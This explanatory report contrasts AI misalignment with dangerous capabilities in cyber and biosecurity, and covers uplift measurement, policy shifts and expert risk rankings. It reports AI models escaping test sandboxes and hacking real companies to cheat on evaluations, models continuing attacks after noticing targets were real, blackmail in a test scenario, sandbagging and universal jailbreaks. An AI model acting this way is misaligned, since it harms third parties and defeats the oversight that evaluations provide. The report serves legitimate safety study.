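# Misalignment and dangerous capabilities in frontier AI: cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear security

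## What is the difference between how a model behaves and what it enables?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. People use these models to write text and code, and increasingly as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Engineers train such a model on data rather than programming it rule by rule, so nobody can tell from its numerical parameters what it will do in a new situation, or everything it is able to do.

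Whether a model behaves as its makers intend is a separate question from what it lets people do that they could not do before. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and user did not intend. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, which can happen even when the model works as intended. Both risks involve dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, whether a person or the model directs them.

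### One ability, three cases

Finding flaws in software is one such ability. Most large programs contain mistakes that an intruder could exploit. A zero-day is a flaw that the program's maker does not yet know about. In May 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that AI tools had helped it find and fix 423 security bugs in one month, according to BGR's *Google Discovers The First Known Case Of Hackers Using AI*.

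Days later Google reported possibly the first known case of criminals using AI to discover a zero-day and turn it into a weapon, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). The flaw let them get past two-factor login on a popular administration tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Observed Using AI to Develop Zero-Day for the First Time* recounts that the criminals had planned to use it on a mass scale, but Google and the tool's maker fixed the flaw first. Google inferred that AI was involved from the attack code, which had textbook-style notes and a made-up severity score.

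In the third case, no person chose the victim. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models taking a test of hacking skill had used a zero-day to escape their sandbox, the sealed test environment, and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because the test answers were there. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) describes this as an attempt to cheat on the evaluation.

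The same skills that allow a model to help Mozilla also allow it to help the criminals. Testing skill alone cannot distinguish the three cases.

### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. For example, capability includes whether a model can find a zero-day, while propensity includes how often it attacks a computer outside its assigned task.

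Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. They start from item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams. There the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability never hurts. Propensities work differently, because too much of a tendency can do as much damage as too little. An investor who takes every gamble does badly, and so does one who takes none. So the formula for a propensity multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

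P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper ends of the band that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. As b_u goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for capability. For a security assistant, the band might start where the assistant is bold enough to probe its user's own system and end well before it would probe anyone else's.

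Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of language models towards more or less of four mild tendencies, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. Estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone. The experiment supports measuring capability and propensity separately, but it doesn't show how often a model will break into a company's systems.

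### Intended by whom?

The model did what the criminals in Google's report intended, so saying that a model "behaves as intended" means little without specifying whose intentions count.

Google DeepMind's answer is the developer's. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the risks of advanced AI into four areas, mainly according to who, if anyone, has bad intent:

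- Misuse: the user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid, has no information that a line needs maintenance, and burns it out.
- Structural risks: harm comes out of the dealings of many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

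Misalignment and misuse can overlap, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company. The distinction also assumes that the developer means well. If a group trained a model for its own attacks, the victims would be no better off, but the case would count as neither misuse nor misalignment.

A developer's restrictions can also conflict with a user's needs when the user is defending against an attack. When Hugging Face detected the intrusion, it first asked Anthropic's Claude models for help, but they refused. BTPM reports that their safeguards, the measures meant to reduce harmful use, treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one. Hugging Face defended itself with a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai instead.

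Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly when they apply it to a machine. In their usage, a system "knows" the reason for a harm if that reason is present in the model or its training, even if the model could not put it into words. If the harm depends on a fact about the surroundings that the model never received, they count it as a mistake.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate how a model behaves from what it enables. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In each run, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding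 with the outside firm that ran the test environment.

By DeepMind's definitions that looks like a mistake, since the crucial fact was missing. Anthropic likewise judges the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. But in all four runs by an older model, Opus 4.7, the model eventually noted in its written reasoning that the target was real, and continued the attack. Another model, Mythos 5, wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then took the date of 2026 as evidence that the setting was staged, and published it. A third, newer model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Differences between the models therefore probably explain some of what happened, in addition to the faulty sandbox, although Anthropic warns that the incidents were not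 a controlled comparison.

*Another bot from a top AI company escapes and hacks multiple firms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes critics who blame the companies. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI said that Anthropic had built such a bad jail that its models had decent reason to treat the outside world as part of the simulation. The investor Bill Gurley objected to companies talking about their own models in the third person. Both have a point about responsibility, but even if the companies are to blame, it is still unclear how the next model will behave in a poorly secured environment.

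Misalignment also differs from unreliability. *Off Target* (2026), a CNAS working paper on AI in national security, gives the example of a system that has learned to aim at the wrong targets. More capability usually helps an unreliable system, but it may only improve this one's aim at the wrong targets. Such errors can stay hidden in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right.

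### Two sums

The harm that a model adds through misuse has a simple form:

added harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × loss per success.

If criminals attempt a type of attack 1,000 times a year and a model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, expected successes rise from one to three. If each success costs its victims $5 million, the model adds $10 million of expected harm a year.

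The difference inside the brackets is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success due to the model. The word also covers gains in speed and scale. In this example, the uplift could be reported as a tripling or as a fifth of a percentage point, but neither figure shows how much it matters. If there were ten attempts a year instead of 1,000, the model would add one success every fifty years. That would be negligible for burglary, but for an attack that killed a million people, it would mean 20,000 expected deaths a year.

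Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond a baseline, which is what existing tools and other available models already make possible. If a model that anyone can download already raises the success rate to 0.25%, a new one that raises it to 0.3% adds half a success a year rather than two. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied this reasoning to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It found the marginal risk low for one kind of misuse, where AI could also help defenders, and considerable for another, where defence looked hard. The principle has gained acceptance, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against such baselines.

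Google's case involving criminals has the same gap. The attack code is good evidence that they used AI, but it cannot show whether they would have found the flaw without it, and nobody can calculate the uplift without knowing that.

A model may also change the number of attempts and the loss per success, which the formula holds fixed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes "efficacy uplift", a higher chance of success, from "volume uplift", more attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack richer and better-defended victims. Suppose the model in the example also doubles the attempts to 2,000 and doubles the loss per success to $10 million. Expected harm then rises from $5 million a year to $60 million, where the simple formula would have given $15 million. Because estimates of these quantities are uncertain, the companion paper,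 *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), uses ranges supplied by experts and simulates many draws from them, which gives a spread of possible harm instead of a single number.

For misalignment the sum is different:

harm = consequential tasks × rate of harmful action × chance that nothing stops it × loss.

If companies give a model a million consequential tasks and it takes a harmful action in one of every 100,000, it takes ten harmful actions. If checks catch nine of them, one gets through. This sum has no "without the model" term, because without the model no one would take those actions. One could subtract the harm that human staff would have done in the same jobs, but that answers a different question, about replacing workers. The number of tasks grows with ordinary, well-meant use, including the developers' own tests, whereas the number of attempts in the misuse sum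 depends on how many people wish to do harm.

Anthropic's review provides a rare real count of break-ins, which occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate does not apply to everyday use because the runs were hacking exercises and Anthropic had switched off the classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests and answers) that it applies to its public models.

### Which evidence answers which question

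The practice of pairing dangerous-capability evaluations with alignment evaluations goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a joint paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model could do. The paper lists nine abilities to look for, among them cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation, which includes breaking out of the model's computing environment. Alignment evaluations test whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by seeking power or resisting shutdown.

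Capability tests and records of a model's behaviour can't substitute for each other. A high score on a hacking test helps estimate the success rate in the misuse calculation, but not how often the model will attack unasked. Even if a model has behaved well for a long time, that is weak evidence of what a determined criminal could use it to do. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence about both capability and behaviour, because the models found a way out and took it.

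Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment tests to be harder to build than capability tests. A model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. Testers would have to cover a very wide range of situations, and a model able to recognise a test might behave well only during tests. Capability tests can also miss abilities, since a model may fail only because the testers did not find the right way to prompt it. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance.

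The paper's rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse, misalignment or both. A model that cannot cause such harm is safe even if it is misused or misaligned. If it can, both misuse and misalignment become concerns. The two overlap because Shevlane and colleagues count resisting malicious users as part of alignment, so a model that helps a criminal on request also fails on behaviour.

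### Why cyber, biological and nuclear security

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. AI also causes many other harms, such as fraud and biased decisions, but the security domains are treated separately partly because the possible losses are so large. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Shah and colleagues argue that society can release most technologies in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it, but this approach fails when the first failure is a catastrophe.

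These fields are also dual-use, meaning the same knowledge serves both protection and attack. Mozilla's bug-hunting is one example, and research on how a virus spreads can help either a vaccine maker or an attacker. A developer cannot remove the dangerous knowledge without losing much of the useful knowledge.

Police, intelligence services and the law already prevent most deliberate mass harm by making it difficult or unattractive, as Shah and colleagues point out. New defences take time to build, and AI could weaken the existing ones by giving expertise to more people, helping them avoid detection, and replacing the accomplices that a large plot would otherwise need.

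Shah and colleagues single out cyber risks because AI is likely to be especially strong in digital work and so much material on cyberattacks is public. Among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, they rank biological ones highest because a pathogen can spread by itself, defence is difficult and the barrier to entry is relatively low. They still call for vigilance about AI that makes nuclear weapons easier to obtain. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offences and AI acting outside human control, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

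## When and why did policy turn towards dangerous capabilities?

In 2023 governments worried about misuse and misalignment together. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint declaration at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) says that substantial risks might come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

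Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

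Biden's officials listed loss of control alongside weapons, but they treated it as another capability a model might have. Their definition did not cover how often a model would try to escape human control.

The first company safety policies took the same approach. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a model reached the third "AI Safety Level" if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed early signs of an ability to act autonomously. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December and tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Both companies covered loss of control by watching for the abilities that a misaligned model would need. Policy leaned towards capabilities well before any government AI institute dropped "safety" from its name.

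### Two institutes change their names

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 11 February his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

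The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* sets out the institute's new focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle nevertheless said its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

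That is only partly right. When the institute launched in 2023, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, and eWeek called the new focus a significant departure from that goal. But misalignment remained part of the institute's remit. Ten days after Munich, Kyle warned in a statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and said that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended aims.

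On 22 May 2025, between the British and American renamings, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level-three protections switched on, the first time it had done so for any model. They included classifiers to block help with biological and other CBRN weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model had dangerous capabilities, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that the model had them. It also published the results of alignment tests, including a fictional scenario in which Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Those results triggered no comparable protections, because the company's policy tied protections to capabilities.

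Twelve days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). He said the change would help the department "evaluate and understand the capabilities" of AI systems, CIO Dive reported. He also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

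The US institute's mission now centres on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Unlike Biden's definition, this list omits evasion of human control, as well as nuclear and radiological weapons. The institute still examines behaviour in one respect, looking for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in the systems of America's adversaries. Its mission also includes resisting burdensome foreign regulation and keeping the United States dominant in technical standards. The current text is on *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page of the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute took this name, its third, after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Tom's Hardware's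 *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the order.

### Did the mission narrow?

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, argued that a focus on security is measurable but potentially narrow, while "safety" implies a commitment to reduce harm broadly and consider long-term risks. They also analysed 10,068 public comments on the Trump administration's AI plan. About 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development with fewer rules, while close to 94% of those from civil society stressed safety, responsible AI and the public interest. Respondents were self-selected, so these figures reflect the views of organised interests on each side better than public opinion.

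The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, saw the British defence partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in the military and intelligence services (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, 2025). It worried that the models' own weaknesses could endanger national security when used there. An institute that helps its government adopt a technology may also find it harder to report that the technology is unsafe.

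Defenders answered that the important work had survived. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His condition, given in the rest of the group's statement, was that Congress give the institute enough money and authority.

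The record since then supports Carson on testing. Under its old name, the US institute set up a taskforce with the defence, energy, homeland security, intelligence and health agencies to test AI for national security risks. NIST reports that more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. NIST's list of the US institute's work shows that the American and British institutes ran joint tests under their old names and have worked together again under their new ones. The US institute's researchers have even studied a problem of model behaviour, cheating on evaluations of AI agents.

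The institute has continued testing, but this does not address the complaint by Carvão and colleagues, which is about what it tests for. The American institute's stated mission did narrow, dropping loss of control among other things. In Britain, the narrower mission dropped bias and free speech. People often describe both changes as a move "from safety to security", which hides this difference.

### The American reversal of 2026

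Trump's officials came into office opposed to Biden's approach of testing advanced models before release. They changed their minds in spring 2026 after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software flaws (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The US institute signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and disclosed that it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said future models should be released only after being "proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

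The policy that followed was weaker than Hassett's comparison had suggested. Trump cancelled a first version of an executive order and on 2 June signed a narrower one that did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Still, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in the new order (14409) resemble tasks in the Biden order that Trump had rescinded.

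The administration reversed its view of government testing, but not its view of what to test for. Goldman writes that officials presented the new evaluations mainly as a response to immediate national security risks, rather than to ethical concerns or existential dangers. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the change a "180" and feared that evaluations would become another political tool for the administration to own. Funding was another concern. In January 2026 Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand the institute, which the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered underfunded compared with its foreign counterparts.

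### Why capabilities?

Capabilities are easier to test than alignment, as Shevlane and colleagues expected from the outset, and the phrase "demonstrable risks" in the American mission favours risks that can be tested. But the difference was just as large in 2023, when governments named both misalignment and dangerous capabilities as dangers. Ease of testing can therefore explain why a focus on capabilities lasts, but not why it sharpened in 2025.

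The focus on dangerous capabilities also suits the agencies that have to do the work. Intelligence services, defence laboratories and police forces already employ people who understand malware and pathogens, and they hold secret information that a company's testers lack. No ministry had an existing department for AI systems that pursue the wrong aims. For work on dangerous capabilities, the British institute could draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, and the American one on the National Security Agency.

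Misuse also involves an adversary. Kyle promised to protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions", and the US institute has published assessments of several Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. If an American company's model misbehaves on its own, there is no foreign enemy or criminal gang to blame, and the government would have to restrain the company.

A political explanation best fits the timing of the 2025 changes. By then, many Republicans associated "AI safety" with regulation and with policing speech. According to The National (2026), the party's 2024 platform had promised a completely different approach from Biden's. Lutnick's remark about censorship was in the same spirit. A programme about hackers and bioweapons could keep these politicians' support if it dropped the word "safety". Britain's disclaimer about bias and free speech came soon after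 Vance's speech, so ministers may have had Washington in mind. But Kyle cited crime, national security and economic growth, all domestic reasons, and nothing published disproves his account.

By 2026, politics had turned against AI oversight, so that year's events need a different explanation. Officials who distrusted the whole idea of oversight took up testing because a model had shown it could find serious flaws in widely used software. Arguments about long-term risk had not persuaded them.

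### Misalignment returns

A different kind of demonstration came in the summer of 2026, with the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote publicly about "loss of control" and called for developers to pace the release of new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. Trump blamed "negative forces" for such talk, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

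Trump's government nonetheless took up the question. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems behave as designed, and to try to stop them from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. These are in effect commitments about alignment. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", so the accord is better evidence of the signatories' concerns than of any outside control over them.

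In October the American government returned to the problem of AI evading human control, this time treating it as a cybersecurity problem. The US institute, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents, without being instructed to, undermine the limits their operators set. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes steps that range from watching for unexpected activity to confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. A task group on agent monitoring and containment, part of the institute's industry consortium, commented on the draft. The consortium had dropped "safety" from its name that year and announced a new focus on innovation and adoption.

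### How experts ranked the dangers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on whether specialists themselves regard dangerous capabilities as the greater threat. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's ratings and reasons. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

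The panel considered 24 risks, but each expert estimated severity only for risks in their own field, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI-specific measures, and then assuming that they would add practical, cost-effective ones.

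| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Dangerous capabilities ranked first in probability. Three risks tied for first in average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics (races between developers). Misalignment was not among the five most severe risks.

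The study's "dangerous capabilities" category covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems or accidents, and its list of abilities includes deception and self-proliferation. Its rating therefore cannot show that experts fear misuse more than misalignment. Only "weapons and cyberattacks" is limited to people deliberately using AI, so the fairer comparison is between that category, at 21.0%, and misalignment, at about 17%. The difference suggests only a slight lean towards misuse, because the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 15.1% to 27.5% and different groups of experts rated the two risks.

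When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice (26.8% of experts), ahead of power centralisation (23.5%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

There are reasons to be cautious about the probabilities. Some of the experts volunteered, and volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. Because the definition of catastrophe includes a financial threshold, a very costly cyberattack could count as one without killing anyone. The panel also finished before Mythos and the breaches of 2026, so its ranking may be out of date.

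### How much of a shift?

Government policy turned towards dangerous capabilities more clearly in the United States than in Britain. The US government removed loss of control from its AI institute's stated priorities in 2025, then returned to it in autumn 2026 through voluntary audits and incident guidance. Britain renamed its institute, dropped social harms and added crime, but kept misalignment in the mission and funded research on it.

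Companies hardly shifted towards dangerous capabilities, because their thresholds had been based on capabilities since 2023. Their later revisions gave misalignment more attention in some cases and less in others. In February 2025, the same month that Britain dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute, Google DeepMind added a section to its safety framework on deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. OpenAI's revision that April kept biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity among its main categories and added AI self-improvement. It put long-range autonomy, nuclear weapons and sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability in a test, on a second list for further study. By October 2026 Anthropic was warning potential investors of "existential risk to humanity" in its prospectus, Tom's Hardware reported.

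There is little sign of a similar shift among researchers. In late 2025, after both institutes had changed their names, specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues still put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment close to the chance from weapons and cyberattacks, though a single survey cannot show change over time.

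## How is the help a model gives an attacker measured?

Testers estimate uplift in five main ways: automated question sets, probing by experts, long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, randomised trials with human participants, and records of real misuse. Only the trials directly compare people who have the model with people who don't. The other methods measure something related, such as what the model knows, and testers have to infer the uplift from that.

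### Question sets

The easiest test to run is an exam that software can give and grade. One of the best known, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions written by PhD-level virologists about practical laboratory problems. Leading models score about 52% on it and human experts about 22%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Testers can repeat an exam like this on every new model, so it is good for tracking progress. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that it imitates misuse less well, because a real attacker asks, fails and asks again.

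A model's lead over experts can also be less impressive than it sounds. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best models outscored biology specialists by up to 60% on open-ended questions. The specialists scored only 38%, so a score 60% higher is about 61%. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that testers should be more careful and open about how they obtain such human scores.

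A test is saturated when the leading models all score near the top, so their scores no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The virology test is not yet saturated. But tests lose some of their value for safety earlier, once models stop failing them. A low score is reassuring because a model that cannot answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone make one, but a high score does not establish whether a model could help. According to Zhang, Anthropic warned in February 2026 that clearly ruling out that a model had reached its next capability threshold might "soon be difficult or impossible" with existing tests.

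### Experts and simulated attacks

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. They can follow up on a surprising answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow, and a single success proves that the model can give such help. But a red team usually has no control group, and its findings depend on who took part and what resources they had.

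In an agent task, the tester gives the model tools and a goal, then lets it work without human help. For cyberattacks, the tester may use a cyber range, a network of computers built to resemble a target. One of AISI's ranges contains nine "flags", short pieces of text that an agent can reach only by completing a stage of the attack. The flags show where in the attack a model gets stuck, which a question set cannot do. In results up to October 2025, models captured the easiest of the first three flags more often over time, but seldom captured the other two.

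AISI also rates cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need for them. In one set, AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. That set covers only some of the skills used in real attacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. A model that fails a task on its own may also be very useful to a person who can do the one step it cannot.

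### Trials with people

In a randomised trial, testers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model. This makes the groups similar on average, so testers can attribute a difference in results to the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends a third arm in which the model does the task alone. If the model does as well alone as with a person, the participants may have been passing on its answers.

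*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists what can go wrong in these trials. People in the control group may secretly use an AI model, which makes the tested model look less helpful than it is. The developer may update the model during the trial. Even a well-run trial measures only how much one model helps one group of people with one task, and newer models may be released before the results are published.

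Many trials are also too small. Suppose that two of 20 people succeed without the model and six of 20 succeed with it. The success rate has tripled, but under Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 24% of the time. Researchers would report "no significant uplift", and a careless reader would take that to mean there was none. The guidelines call for effect sizes with confidence intervals, which would show the range of uplift consistent with the data. They also require a p-value below 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05. This reduces false positives but makes small trials miss even more real effects, which may be the worse mistake when the capability is dangerous.

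*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot and argues that trials should measure success at several points in the procedure and observe how people use the model, instead of reducing the outcome to one yes-or-no result. This gives more information per participant and shows which step the model helped with.

### Records of real misuse

Police files, company reports and investigations of break-ins are the only evidence about actual attackers. They can show that criminals use a model and what they use it for. Like Google's report on the zero-day, however, they rarely show what the attackers would have managed without the model. They also omit attempts that nobody noticed. Zhang adds that the investigation of a cyberattack typically begins at the break-in, because the preparation may leave few traces. Attackers might also ask a model for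 a lot of help while preparing. These records accumulate only after a model is in use, so they cannot guide the decision to release it.

### Why testers remove the refusals

Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the public version may measure the refusals instead of what the model can do. Attackers can often get past refusals. AISI has found a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards across a range of harmful requests, for every system it has tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. With an open-weight model, a user can remove the refusals cheaply. Testing a version without refusals therefore shows roughly what a determined attacker could get.

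Testing a model without its safeguards does not show what an ordinary user would get. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that companies should test the model both with and without safeguards, since either result alone can mislead. Publishing only the result with safeguards hides what a jailbreak would release, while publishing only the result without them leaves out the protection they provide.

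Testing agents with few restrictions can itself cause harm. AISI gives agents open internet access and switches off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in one such cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Even after removing refusals, testers can underestimate a model if they use it badly. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that bring out the most a model can do. AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model had not changed. With the better scaffold, it reached a 25% success rate while processing only about 13% as much text as with an unoptimised one.

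The result also depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a 4.9% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A tester who stops after five might call the model nearly harmless, while an attacker with money for computing would keep going. A test can also understate a model's ability if it uses weak prompts, poor tools or a small budget, or if the model recognises the test and holds back. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

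### Three ways to state one result

Let p₀ be the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it. Researchers can report the uplift as

absolute difference = p₁ − p₀

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so a 20% success rate means odds of one to four. The risk ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal when success is rare, and they differ more as it becomes common.

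In one AISI study, non-experts wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure with viruses. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. An odds ratio of 4.7 fits very different pairs of success rates:

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Risk ratio | Absolute difference |
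|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 points |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 | 24 points |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 32 points |
| 80% | 95% | 1.2 | 15 points |

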